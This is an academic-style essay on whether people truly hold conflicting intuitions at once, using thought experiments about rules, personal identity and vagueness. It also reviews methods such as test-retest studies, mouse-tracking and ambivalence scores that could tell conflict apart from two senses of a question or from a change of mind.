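Another worry is that people half remember indirect realism from science lessons. A person who accepted both views would then have one intuition and one learned belief, like someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines. In their companion paper, *Scientific or Naïve?*, Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt asked 200 people to rate how scientifically accurate the statements were. On average, participants rated the concrete indirect realist statements slightly below the midpoint and the direct realist ones slightly above it. In the main studies, people who had studied science, psychology or philosophy at a higher level also agreed with each view about as much as people who hadn't. So people don't seem to accept indirect realism because they think science has established it.

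Allen and colleagues trace direct realism to our everyday knowledge of what happens when people see things, such as the fact that nothing must block the line of sight. They suggest that indirect realism may come from a rough model that the brain uses to keep track of attention. This model represents attention as something in the head that is pointed at a target. When the target is one of our own thoughts or experiences, it too appears to be an object inside the head, so we would naturally suppose that there is an inner picture for us to look at.

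The studies of vision didn't test this explanation, although it draws on other research about attention. If it is correct, almost everyone has both sources, and people differ mainly in whether they notice the conflict and what they do about it. Many of those who took sides might then also have been drawn to the other view, much as Knobe supposes. But we can't tell from the explanation how often the two sources are active together.

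### What happens at a single moment

Even the participants who firmly agreed with both views might never have been drawn to both at once. They rated dozens of statements in random order, each about a different object. When someone read that they see just the orange, the direct view may have come to mind and seemed obviously true. When they read the one about the tomato several statements later, the indirect view may have come to mind and seemed obviously true as well. Such a person would have high, stable averages for both views and might well recognise the contradiction when someone pointed it out.

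This is a more orderly version of the independent draws in the rules study. Someone who switched between the views at random would agree with about half of the direct realist statements and reject the rest, so their averages would be near the midpoint. If instead the wording of each statement determined which view came to mind, the person would agree with nearly all of them. The fragmentation theory makes this quite plausible because, on that theory, different sentences can call up different beliefs.

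The compatibility question presented two opposed statements about the same bus together and asked whether both could be true. This came close to testing for conflicting intuitions. One small addition would have made it such a test, which was to have participants rate how strongly each statement seemed true to them at that moment, with both still on the screen.

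## Conflict or two senses of one question

Most people who accepted both views of vision said, once they saw the statements side by side, that the two could not both be true. With other questions, people may accept both answers because they think both are true. For example, someone asked on a Monday whether the restaurant on the corner is closed might answer "yes and no", because it doesn't open on Mondays but is still in business. Since "closed" can mean "not serving today" or "shut down for good", this person has no reason to feel torn, and would contradict themselves only if they meant yes and no in the same sense.

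"Violate the rule" may have two senses, as "closed" does. It could mean going against the rule's wording or against its purpose, and the singer did only the first. Someone who agrees both that she violated the rule and that she did not might then be correct in both answers.

### Dual character concepts

The two senses of "closed" are easy to tell apart. In 2013, Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that some words have two senses that are harder to notice, because they express *dual character concepts*. Such a concept has two criteria, one based on concrete features and the other on a value that those features usually serve.

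In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe describes a physics professor who spends her days running experiments and writing papers, but who doesn't care about the truth and clings to her theory whatever the evidence. She is a scientist by the concrete features of the job, but not by the value behind it. People tend to agree that she is a scientist in one sense, but that she isn't truly one if you think about what being a scientist really means. In *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*, Phillips and Plunkett (2023) describe the reverse case, someone who cares deeply about empirical knowledge but hasn't yet had the training to pursue it.

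Not every word works like this. It sounds odd to say that a woman is clearly your second cousin in one sense but ultimately, given what it really means to be a second cousin, isn't one at all. Knobe reports that participants thought such sentences made sense for "friend" and "poem" but not for "second cousin" or "table of contents".

Almeida (2024) extends the idea to law in *A dual character theory of law*, suggesting that an unjust statute is a law in one sense and not in another. Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people use two opposing criteria even for natural kinds such as water. It is less clear that these words have two meanings, as "closed" does. Keiser argues in *Dual Character Concept Terms* that they do, on the grounds that French and Spanish mark the difference between them.

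### Breaking a rule "in a narrow sense"

Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen (2023), in *Rule is a dual character concept*, apply the idea to cases like the singer's. When someone blamelessly goes against a rule's text, about half of participants say that the person violated the rule. Almeida and colleagues compare three explanations for this:

- Saying that someone violated a rule suggests that they are to blame, so some people avoid saying it about an innocent person.
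- The concept of a rule has a single criterion that combines text and purpose.
- The concept has two criteria, text and purpose, and each is enough for a violation in one sense.

The results of two of their studies don't fit the explanation based on blame. In another study, a linguistic test gave different results for the concept of a rule than for some concepts that do have a single combined criterion. Three more studies supported the dual character view.

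According to Knobe, participants who saw two statements back to back tended to agree with both. One was that the agent violated the rule "in a narrow sense", and the other was that, if you think about what violating the rule really means, the agent "did not truly violate the rule".

This is some evidence that people separate two senses, but weak evidence of conflict. The phrases "in a narrow sense" and "truly" keep the statements from contradicting each other. Someone whose only intuition is that the singer did nothing wrong could still agree that she broke the rule "in a narrow sense", just to acknowledge the wording. The "there is a sense" answers in the first two ship studies had the same weakness.

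### The man who is and isn't Phineas

The story of Phineas comes from a 2015 study by Kevin Tobia, which also had a version where the accident turns a cruel man kind. When Phineas became cruel, participants' average rating of whether he was still Phineas fell near the middle of the scale. When he became kind, they tended to say he was still Phineas. He changes between the same kind and cruel personalities in both versions, so his resemblance to his former self doesn't easily explain the difference.

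Knobe explains this by what people think Phineas was "really all about". People tend to think a kind man is good deep down, so they see the cruel man after the accident as failing to live up to Phineas's own values. They are less sure about a man who starts out cruel. Some think he too was good deep down, in which case the accident made him more like his true self.

To test this, Knobe had 205 people read one of the two versions and rate a single sentence from 1 to 7. The sentence said that in a sense the man is clearly still Phineas, but that ultimately he is "not truly Phineas at all". The average rating was 5.5 when Phineas had become cruel and 4.6 when he had become kind.

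Each person rated both claims in one sentence, so the high average for the cruel man can't come from some people accepting only the first claim and others accepting only the second. But the other average, 4.6, is also above the midpoint, even though on Knobe's account many readers of that version should have rejected the second claim. The wording may encourage agreement, since it refers to what readers would "have to say" if they thought about what it really means to be Phineas. The gap between the two averages is therefore better evidence than either average alone.

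### Whether the same people accept both

When people rate the two claims separately, averages can be misleading. Suppose everyone agrees that a cynical painter is an artist and that an unfunny comedian isn't really a comedian. Average agreement across the two cases would be middling for both "is" and "is not", even though nobody accepted both claims about the same person.

Phillips and Plunkett found something like this when they repeated the 2013 research with its original descriptions. Of the ten words, only "friend" clearly had average ratings above the midpoint for both claims. Participants mostly thought that "artist", "criminal" and "theory" applied, and that "comedian", "mentor", "argument" and "minister" did not.

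Individuals agreed with both claims 15% of the time for supposed dual character words and 22% of the time for control words, while random answers would give about 25%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because about half of the data came from new descriptions that Phillips and Plunkett had written to remove the pattern from the first group and produce it in the second. One described a table of contents with the wrong titles and page numbers.

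Still, 15% is low. People usually didn't accept both claims, even though the wording let them do so without contradiction. So for these words, most of the variation seems to come from how people judge different cases, or from disagreement between people, rather than from individuals who have both senses in mind. Likewise, the share of individuals who agreed with both of Almeida and colleagues' statements about rules is more informative than the two averages.

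### Borderline cases

People sometimes accept an apparent contradiction even without a qualifier like "in one sense." They do this with vague words, which have no sharp boundary. In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier report that people accept such sentences about borderline cases, such as "he is tall and not tall" said of a man of middling height.

Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, tested the word "near". Ripley showed 149 students a slide with seven pairs of a circle and a square, from far apart to touching. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For some students, the sentence was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". About half of all the students agreed most with their sentence in the middle of the series. Most students gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7, and only 14 gave every pair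 a 1.

The students might have taken "near" in two slightly different senses within the sentence. To check this, Ripley gave others a shorter version, "The circle both is and isn't near the square". If I say "Mona sees you, and Louie sees you", I can turn from one listener to another halfway through, so that "you" refers to two people. But "Mona sees you, and Louie does too" has to mean that they see the same person. Similarly, "near the square" occurs only once in the shorter sentence, so it should be harder to give it two meanings. Agreement still peaked in the middle of the series, which counts against one kind of shift in sense but not every kind.

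The same pattern appeared when another group rated the claim that the circle "neither is nor isn't" near the square, so it's doubtful that the students had two strong contrary intuitions. Someone drawn to both answers shouldn't find "neither" a good description, and very few people chose it in the ship studies. Perhaps the students used both kinds of sentence to say that the circle was somewhere in between.

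One way to spell this out is to let truth come in degrees. If "the circle is near the square" is true to degree *v*, its negation is true to degree 1 − *v*. On the usual version of this theory, a sentence joining the two with "and" is only as true as the less true of them, so it can never be more than 0.5 true. A student who thought this way would have one graded judgement and no conflict. But ratings should then fall near the middle of the scale, and too many were 6s and 7s for that.

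The singer clearly went against the wording and clearly kept nobody awake. That makes her unlike a man of middling height, who is a borderline case because he falls partway along a single scale. She would resemble him only if text and purpose formed one combined criterion, a view that Almeida and colleagues reject.

Ripley also noticed that some students seemed to ignore half of their sentence, reading "near and not near" as just "near". Some of Knobe's participants may have done the same with Phineas.

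### Telling two senses from conflict

Researchers could try to tell whether someone has conflicting intuitions or two senses in mind by asking whether both answers can be true together. If the person says no but still finds each answer compelling, that suggests conflict. If they say yes, they probably have two senses in mind. Knobe's participants in effect said yes about the cruel man, but the sentence they rated already distinguished the senses. A fairer test would use the plain sentences "the man is Phineas" and "the man is not Phineas".

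Even adding "both, in different senses" to the list of answers might change how people understand the question. Alxatib and Pelletier warn of a similar problem with vague words. If researchers offer an option besides "true" and "false", participants may take "true" to mean "completely true".

Another approach is to specify one sense of the question and see whether people still feel torn. Knobe imagines that the man goes to a bank to withdraw money. It would be absurd for the clerk to refuse on the grounds that he isn't Phineas. If readers who felt torn about the original question feel no inclination to say that the man at the bank isn't Phineas, they had probably been understanding the original question in two senses. If some still feel that the cruel man has no claim to the kind man's savings, they have conflicting intuitions about the question in a single sense.

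A study by Brian Earp and colleagues, which Knobe describes, comes close to this. Robin signs a document refusing resuscitation in certain circumstances, and dementia later changes her character. Participants were no less inclined to think that doctors should follow the document if she had lost good traits than if she had lost bad ones. So the difference between the two Phineas stories seems to disappear when the question is practical. But the result doesn't show how many people felt some pull against following the document in either version. In other research, people were less inclined to punish someone for an old offence if they had since changed a great deal, so a change of character can affect answers to practical questions too.

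It may also be hard to get everyone to read the question in the same sense. Phillips and Plunkett told participants about Greg, who paints whatever is in fashion and only wants to make money. Some read that artists in a café were gossiping about whether Greg counts as an artist. Others read that a firm of tax lawyers needed to know in order to assign his case to the right lawyer. Across ten such stories, average agreement with the denial ("Greg is not an artist") was 49 out of 100 in contexts like the café and 42 in contexts like the law firm. The context made a difference, but agreement was still far from zero in contexts like the law firm. Some participants may have had the other sense in mind, or they may have understood the lawyers' question and still felt inclined to say no.

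It also helps to ask whether a person has to give up one of the answers. Suppose a friend of Phineas says "It isn't really him any more", and the bank then confirms that he is the account holder. If she meant that the man had betrayed everything Phineas stood for, she has nothing to take back. If she meant that Phineas no longer exists, she has to give up either that claim or the idea that this man is Phineas. The dual character account predicts the first reaction. Nichols's theory of thick and thin conceptions of the self fits the second better, because it gives contrary answers to whether the same self has survived. The evidence about Phineas so far leans towards two senses, but nobody seems to have asked participants what they would take back.

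### Why two senses don't rule out conflict

A question with two senses can still produce conflicting intuitions. Knobe regards the two criteria of a dual character concept as opposing processes, so someone who reads about the professor should have an intuition from each. If the reader has each intuition about a different sense of "scientist", the two aren't contrary. But a reader might have the intuitions "she is a scientist" and "she isn't", and distinguish the senses only later, while trying to reconcile them. That reader did have conflicting intuitions, and the two senses explain why.

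A researcher could find such readers by asking people how strongly they are drawn to each plain answer, then introducing the distinction and asking again. If the ratings fall, those people were probably torn because they had confused two senses of the question.

For some people, the pull might not fade. Nobody has to decide which sense of "closed" is right, but the town must either fine the singer or let her off, whether or not philosophers can accept both answers about her. Someone who sees clearly that she broke the rule in one sense and not in the other may still be drawn towards each decision, because knowing the difference doesn't settle which sense should count.

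## Conflict or a change of mind: stability and timing

Someone might have the intuition on Monday that the singer violated the rule, and on Thursday that she did not, without ever feeling torn. In most of the studies so far, participants answered questions in a single sitting, so the results can't show how common this is. Even within one sitting, a person's intuition may change between questions or while they are making up their mind.

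When a person has contrary intuitions about a case, the two may be related in time in any of these ways:

- **Replacement:** one intuition gives way to the other for good.
- **Wavering:** the person goes back and forth, with only one intuition present at a time. The usual comparison is the Necker cube, in which viewers see first one face and then another in front, but never both.
- **Conflict:** both intuitions are present together.

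These lead to different predictions, though the predictions overlap:

| | Answers when asked again | Time taken to answer | Movement towards the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Change once and then stay the same | Normal, unless the change happens while answering | Straight, or with one sharp turn |
| Wavering | May switch back and forth | Normal if people give whichever answer they have in mind, longer if they hesitate | Straight on some occasions, with sharp turns on others |
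| Conflict | Steady if the same side usually wins, otherwise variable | Longer | Bent towards the other answer on most occasions |

### Asking again a week later

Some of the best data on repeated answers come from studies of moral dilemmas. In one online study, 288 people, nearly all British, read six stories in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They rated each sacrifice from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 for "neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same stories again. The researchers had changed the characters' names so that people would be less likely to remember the stories.

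For the average dilemma, 49% of people changed their rating, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who crossed moved by 3.56 points on average, more than half the scale's length. Still, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, so most people's positions were fairly steady.

A reversal could mean that someone changed their mind. If so, they should usually keep the new answer, so the researchers asked a third time after another week. The odds of a reversal this time were about five times as high for people who had already reversed their judgement about the same dilemma as for people who had not, after adjusting for some people and some dilemmas being less stable in general. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the stories or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Lasting changes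 of mind therefore seem to explain only a minority of reversals.

Guessing is harder to rule out. Someone who chose every rating at random would cross the midpoint about 37% of the time. If 38% of the sample had done this and nobody else had ever crossed, the overall rate would have been 14%. That many people probably didn't answer at random, because the researchers had removed everyone who failed an attention check. They concluded that the changes came from many people who each changed on a few dilemmas. But those people may have guessed only on the dilemmas they found hard.

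A lasting conflict that people resolve differently from week to week would also produce reversals, but possibly only a few. Suppose everyone feels torn every time, but each person gives the answer they favour on 92% of occasions. The chance that someone gives opposite answers on two occasions is then 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%. So answers could be about as stable as those in the study even if everyone were permanently torn. Stable answers are therefore not evidence against Knobe's thesis, and the reversals are only weak evidence for it.

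The study does count against the idea, which Knobe considered for legal rules, that a person has only one intuition about a case and chance decides which. If everyone had the same chance of having a given intuition each time they read a dilemma, the correlation between their first and second ratings would be near zero.

### A fast answer and a considered one

A change can also happen within seconds. To catch it, psychologists use the two-response method, in which people answer the same question twice. *Adieu Bias* (2024), a study of reasoning among French speakers, used a typical version. Participants briefly saw a grid with four dots and had to memorise the pattern. They then had three seconds to answer a problem. Next, they picked out the pattern from four options and answered the problem again at their own pace. The time limit and the memory task make it unlikely that the first answer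 comes from careful reasoning.

This method can test the common assumption that people facing the footbridge dilemma first have the intuition that pushing the man is wrong, and that some of them then reason their way to pushing him. Bago and De Neys (2019) rejected this assumption after the four studies reported in *The intuitive greater good*. They concluded that people who choose the greater good don't generally have to correct an earlier intuition against it.

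That helps Knobe with a difficulty in Cushman's theory, which seemed to imply that people choose the better outcome by reasoning. If people can choose it under time pressure and with their memory occupied, they more plausibly have an intuition in its favour. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) accepts that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one, and asks whether there are two processes at all "or just two intuitions". Greene still thinks there are two processes, mainly because of studies of people with brain damage. Knobe's thesis could be true on either view.

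But the two-response method shows only which answer a person gave first. Someone who wants to push the man both times may have felt no reluctance or overridden strong reluctance twice. Someone who switches answers may have felt torn throughout or had one intuition and then the other. *Dual processes and moral conflict* contrasts a serial model, in which people consider the greater good only after having the intuition against harm, with a parallel model, in which they are sensitive to both from the start. Its evidence that people who refuse to push are also intuitively sensitive to the greater good fits the parallel model better.

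The evidence on how hurry and distraction affect answers to moral dilemmas is mixed. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes an experiment in which people read dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for the number 5. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers to dilemmas like the footbridge. However, experiments with over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States found that neither time pressure nor a memory load affected which answers people gave to four trolley-type dilemmas. These results are compatible, since a distraction can delay an answer without changing it.

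The second answer is also not necessarily the person's real verdict, nor the first an error. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) criticises the assumption that deliberate thinking is correct by definition.

### Timed true-or-false questions

Response times can reveal something that the answers don't. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements about science and fractions as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements came in four kinds:

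| Statement | On the naïve theory | On the scientific theory |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks are composed of matter | True | True |
| Numbers are composed of matter | False | False |
| Fire is composed of matter | True | False |
| Air is composed of matter | False | True |

Students took 3.77 seconds on average to judge statements on which the naïve and scientific theories disagreed, compared with 3.32 seconds when the theories agreed. They were also less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subject areas. If learning the science had erased the naïve theory, they should have judged both kinds equally easily. Some had probably never accepted the science, since students got only 47% of the conflicting statements about evolution right. But when the researchers counted only correct answers, the delay was still statistically significant in nine of the ten areas.

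The same researchers published a larger study, with 150 students, in 2012, according to Scientific American. One finding, Shtulman and Young write in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, was that people are slower to agree that bubbles have weight than that bricks do. Even experts show this kind of delay. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite an experiment in which biology professors at Yale took longer to classify plants as living things than to classify animals as living things.

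Allen and colleagues describe the usual explanation, which is that the naïve theory comes to mind first and people have to suppress it before giving the scientific answer. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which people who accepted scientific claims that clash with naïve theories had more activity in areas associated with detecting errors and inhibiting responses.

This is better evidence that the old theory survives than that people have conflicting intuitions. A student may find it intuitive that air isn't matter but only remember from school that it is. And if people suppress the naïve answer before the scientific one comes to mind, they never have both in mind at once.

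A version for the singer could compare her with a neighbour who plays the drums after midnight, which violates both the wording and the purpose of the rule. If people are torn about the singer, they should take longer to judge her than the drummer. But they might take longer just because her case is less familiar or gives them more to think about. To learn more, we need to know what happens before people answer.

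### Following the mouse

Mouse-tracking records how people move towards an answer. Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, describe the standard procedure:

1. The participant clicks a start button at the bottom centre of the screen, and a word such as "whale" appears.
2. The participant moves the cursor to one of two answers in the top corners, such as "fish" and "mammal". The computer records the cursor's position at short intervals, for example every 10 milliseconds.
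3. The researchers flip some of the paths so that all of them end on the same side. They often also convert each path to the same number of points, usually 101, so that they can average them.
4. They draw a straight line from the start of each path to its end, and measure how far the path strays from the line towards the other answer. The greatest distance is the *maximum deviation*.

The method assumes that people begin to move their hands in line with a preference before they have finished deciding. In a replication with 60 people and 19 animals, paths bent more towards the wrong answer for animals that are not typical of their class, such as whales.

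Schneider, van Harreveld and colleagues (2015), in *The path of ambivalence*, used mouse-tracking to study mixed attitudes. Students saw a word or picture and moved the cursor to "positive" or "negative". Some topics were ones that people tend to be ambivalent about, such as abortion and euthanasia, or beer and chocolate. Others were clearly good or bad, such as sunshine and abuse. On a screen two units wide, the average maximum deviations were:

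| Study | Students | Ambivalent topics | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 38 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The students also took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer on the ambivalent topics. But students whose paths bent more were not slower overall, so bend and response time can't simply be measures of the same thing. In the second and third studies, but not the first, the bend was related to how conflicted the students said they felt.

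Schneider and colleagues conclude that people were "literally torn" between the two evaluations. Even if they were, the evaluations need not have been contrary like the intuitions about the singer, which can't both be true. Beer can be both tasty and unhealthy, so someone can consistently see it as partly good and partly bad, but the forced choice makes them pick one word for this mixed attitude.

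### What an average path can hide

An average path can curve smoothly even if none of the individual movements did. Suppose a person makes ten movements. In eight they go straight to their answer, with a maximum deviation of 0. In the other two they set off towards the wrong answer and then turn back, with a maximum deviation of 1. The average maximum deviation is 0.2, the same as if all ten paths had bent gently by 0.2. Ten gentle bends would suggest that both answers attracted the person every time, whereas the mixture would suggest that they had a single inclination in eight movements and changed their mind in two.

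This can happen in real data. Tonn, Schaaf and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling decision errors from action execution in mouse-tracking studies*, reanalysed 12 experiments, many of them their own. Participants moved the cursor to a target on the left or right, which made something appear on the same or the opposite side. Paths bent more when it appeared on the opposite side, and researchers had taken this to mean that people's expectations influenced their movements throughout.

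In one of these experiments, the average maximum deviation was 15.6 pixels when the sides differed and 0.8 when they matched. But participants also started towards the wrong side more often when the sides differed (17.5% of movements against 9.8%). When Tonn and colleagues left those movements out, the difference in curvature disappeared. Each participant's average path had looked smooth, so it did not reveal these movements.

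The same explanation could account for at least part of Schneider and colleagues' results. In their first study, maximum deviation differed by 0.22 between the two kinds of topic. If a movement that starts the wrong way has a maximum deviation of about 1, then 22 extra such movements in every 100 would be enough to produce that difference. Ambivalent topics led to slightly more changes of direction in two of the three studies. The difference in maximum deviation remained after controlling for the number of changes, but that number isn't a direct measure of how many movements started the wrong way.

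The distribution of individual deviations helps distinguish a steady pull from abrupt corrections. If the deviations form two clusters, one near zero and one far above it, the average probably combines straight paths with abrupt corrections. A single cluster that lies further from zero for the difficult cases makes a steady pull more likely. *Computer mouse tracking reveals motor signatures in a cognitive task* describes earlier research that used distributions in this way. Researchers could also plot every path or check, as Tonn and colleagues did, whether the effect remains without the wrong starts.

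Even a gentle bend on every trial may not show conflict. Fischer and Hartmann (2014), in *Pushing forward in embodied cognition*, point out that a path may be more curved just because the person decided later. Someone who moves straight up the screen while thinking, then turns left after deciding, will make a curve without ever being drawn to the right. In their view, only a path that crosses into the other half of the screen is evidence that the other answer attracted the person. But a change of mind could equally produce such a path, so attraction and replacement are hardest to tell apart in these cases.

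Some researchers use curvature to measure competition between answers and the number of changes of direction to measure wavering. Wulff and colleagues found that the two kinds of measures overlap considerably, with an average correlation of 0.50. They also report that recent results suggest people's preferences influence the movement only intermittently. If so, even a person who is drawn to both answers the whole time might move in a few separate steps.

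Mouse-tracking is also harder to use with philosophical thought experiments, because people who have read a whole story about a ship may have decided before they touch the mouse. They will then move straight to their answer, however torn they were. Researchers could hold back a crucial detail until participants click the start button. For the singer, that detail might be the last word of "After midnight, she began to sing" or "After midnight, she began to drum". The distribution of individual paths would still matter, as it does for Knobe and Hannikainen's mouse-tracking study.

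### Whether the intuitions must be simultaneous

Psychologists who study mixed emotions have a similar dispute. In a 2001 study by Jeff Larsen and colleagues, which *Challenge and Threat* summarises, students were more likely to report feeling both happy and sad on the day they moved out than on a typical day. James Russell's theory of emotion seems to make this impossible, because it gives each feeling a single position on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant, and a person can't be at both ends at once. Defenders of such theories can say that the students were describing the good and bad sides of moving out without feeling both emotions, or that they switched quickly between happiness and sadness.

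In *Eliciting mixed emotions*, Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett (2015) combined 63 experiments and found that researchers could produce reports of mixed emotions quite reliably, with an average effect of 0.77 standard deviations. But some of the measures can't distinguish simultaneous feelings from successive ones. One common measure takes the lower of two ratings, so someone who rates happiness 4 and sadness 2 scores 2. A person who was happy during the first half of a film and sad during the second could get the same score.

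Larsen and colleagues have also measured feelings as they happen. Participants hold down one button whenever they feel good and another whenever they feel bad, and the researchers record how long they press both. This rules out slow alternation, since someone who was happy for a minute and then sad for a minute should have released the first button. It can't rule out fast alternation, because someone whose feelings switched several times a second would probably keep both buttons down.

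However finely a researcher divides up time, two states could still alternate too fast for the method to detect. The difference between alternating and simultaneous states may also not be sharp. Berrios and colleagues describe a theory in which rapid alternation between good and bad stimuli can keep both feelings active at the same time.

Strictly speaking, a person who wavers between two answers doesn't have conflicting intuitions, however fast they switch. But most of Knobe's conclusions would still hold if people went back and forth several times while considering the singer, because the same person would still be drawn to each answer. Mugg objected to Sloman that nobody had shown the two answers to be present at the same time. This objection is therefore less damaging to Knobe than it first seems, but it remains serious for Sloman, whose criterion requires the answers to be simultaneous.

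Slow alternation would be a bigger problem. If a person had only the textualist intuition in March and only the purposivist one in April, they would have just one intuition whenever a researcher asked. A survey in either month would then be split because different people had different intuitions that day, even if everyone had both over the year.

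## What confidence and felt conflict show

Answer times and mouse paths are indirect signs of conflict. Researchers can also just ask people how sure they are of their answer about the singer, or how torn they feel. But people can hesitate without having conflicting intuitions, as two of these three readers do:

- Ana feels strongly that the singer violated the rule, and also feels strongly that she did not.
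- Ben thinks the answer depends on how close the nearest neighbour lives, and his copy of the story left that out.
- Chloe understands the story, but neither answer appeals to her.

Only Ana has conflicting intuitions, but all three might mark the middle of a single scale. Priester and Petty (1996) similarly note that if Hamlet rated his attitude to suicide as neutral, the rating would hide his conflict and indecision.

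### Rating each side separately

The usual remedy is to ask two questions. The reader rates how strongly they feel drawn to "she violated the rule", ignoring any pull the other way, and does the same for "she did not". On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very strongly), Ana might answer 6 and 6, and Chloe 1 and 1. Ben's ratings are harder to predict. He might give two low ratings because he is waiting for the missing fact, or two middling ones because each answer seems about equally likely.

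Attitude researchers often ask about the good and bad sides of a topic separately. The University of Florida's *UF Study* (2002) describes a survey in which between a quarter and a third of Florida voters had both positive and negative attitudes about when abortion should be legal. Stephen Craig, the political scientist who led the survey, warned that traditional for-or-against questions alone can't capture such mixed attitudes. As with beer, though, seeing both good and bad in the same law isn't a contradiction, so the singer's two ratings would have to be about the two answers.

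### Turning two ratings into one score

Researchers often combine the two ratings into a single ambivalence score. A common formula comes from Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995). If P and N are the strengths of the two pulls, then:

A = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The formula takes the average strength of the two pulls and subtracts the difference between them. Other researchers use only the weaker rating or multiply the two ratings. The table shows all three scores for Ana, for Chloe, and for Dev, who feels strongly drawn to one answer and not at all to the other.

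| Reader | Ratings | Thompson, Zanna and Griffin | Weaker rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Chloe | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 6 and 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 6 |

Ana scores highest on all three methods. Dev scores lower than Chloe on the first, the same on the second and higher on the third.

The first formula also fits Knobe's thesis poorly, because a person can have two contrary intuitions even if one is stronger, and the formula gives a lower score when the two pulls are unequal. If S is the stronger pull and W the weaker, it simplifies to (3W − S)/2, so strengthening the stronger pull lowers the score. Someone with ratings of 7 and 4 scores 2.5, while someone with ratings of 3 and 3 scores 3, even though the first person is at least moderately drawn to both answers and the second is only faintly drawn to either.

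*Ambivalence versus Valence* makes a related criticism of such formulas. When most people's attitudes are more positive than negative, the weaker rating is nearly always the negative one, so a high score may mainly indicate a negative attitude. The paper recommends keeping the two ratings separate and using regression to see how each relates to feelings of conflict. It tried this with 286 American and 126 Chinese participants and found the results more revealing. Keeping the ratings separate seems right for thought experiments too, since the pair "7 and 4" is more informative than the score of 2.5.

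### Computed conflict and felt conflict

Researchers measure how torn people feel by asking them directly how conflicted or mixed their reactions are. Psychologists call this felt conflict "subjective" ambivalence and the computed score "objective" ambivalence, although both depend on what people say about themselves. The two usually have only a moderate positive correlation, so neither can substitute for the other.

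Unsurprisingly, conflicting intuitions and the feeling of conflict don't always occur together. A reader who thinks about a rule's wording and its purpose at different moments may give two high ratings without feeling a clash. Another may have only one intuition but feel torn because they believe the opposite or wish they could see the case differently.

The most convincing case of conflicting intuitions would be a reader who gives two high ratings and says they feel torn. A reader who gives two high ratings but doesn't feel torn could be taking "violate" in two senses. If a reader feels torn but gives one high and one low rating, something other than a second intuition is probably causing the feeling.

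### Would more information help?

More information should help distinguish Ana from Ben. Ben may be able to answer once he learns that a neighbour lives 40 feet away, but Ana already knew that and is still torn.

The political scientists R. Michael Alvarez and John Brehm built a statistical test around this idea in a 1995 paper on American attitudes to abortion. Some people care both about the sanctity of life and about a woman's right to decide. If these values pull against each other, it should be harder to predict such a person's answers from their religion, education and so on. In simplified form, their model is:

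probability of "yes" = Φ(m/σ)

Here *m* is how far the person's characteristics favour "yes", σ is how unpredictable the person is, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If *m* is 1 and σ is 1, the person has an 84% chance of saying yes. If *m* is still 1 but σ is 2, the chance falls to 69%.

The researchers can then see what makes σ larger or smaller. It should be smaller for well-informed people if the unpredictability comes from a lack of information, but not if it comes from conflicting values. Alvarez and Brehm, in *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?*, write that ambivalence "cannot be altered with additional information". They traced the variability on abortion to conflicting values, but the variability on racial policy to uncertainty. The test doesn't find conflict wherever people's answers vary, which counts in its favour.

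It is still an indirect test of what any one person feels. Suppose 100 people have the same measured characteristics and hold both values, and 69 of them say yes. They may all be torn, or there may be 69 settled supporters and 31 settled opponents who differ in some way the survey didn't record. The model would fit both cases equally well. The test also compares well-informed people with others, rather than informing one person and seeing whether they stop hesitating.

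Researchers could do the latter with a thought experiment. They could ask each reader whether any further fact about that night would settle the question, supply the fact, and repeat the two ratings. Some readers might ask how courts in the town usually interpret its rules. Learning this could settle their answer but leave both pulls as strong as before, so the researchers would need to repeat the ratings as well as the original question.

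### Confidence when two cues disagree

Conflict might also show up as lower confidence. *Biased but in Doubt* (De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman, 2011) tested this with problems in which a stereotype suggests one answer and probability suggests another. In one problem, Jo is picked at random from a sample of 995 women and 5 men. Jo is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes to cruise with friends on Friday nights with loud music and beer. The question is whether Jo is more likely to be a man or a woman. The description suggests a man, but the make-up of the sample strongly favours a woman.

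Each of 247 students solved three problems like this and three in which the numbers and the description agreed. The researchers made the second kind by swapping the sizes of the groups, and each description conflicted with the numbers for half of the students and agreed with them for the other half. After each answer, students rated their confidence from 0% to 100%.

The students chose the answer favoured by the numbers in only 20% of the conflict problems, compared with 95% of the others. Their confidence was about 10 percentage points lower on the conflict problems, and the drop was the same among only the answers that followed the stereotype. It also appeared on the first problem each student saw, so they hadn't simply worked out the design. A second experiment, in which 147 students solved the Linda problem and a similar one, gave similar results.

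So the group sizes had some influence even on people who answered as if they had ignored them. Yet people who think aloud about such problems hardly ever mention the group sizes unless they go on to choose the answer those sizes support. It seems that conflicting information can make people less sure without their being able to say why.

In a third experiment, confidence fell by 10 points among adolescents aged about 16, but by only 4 points among those aged about 13. De Neys and colleagues had predicted this, because the ability to detect conflict is still developing at 13.

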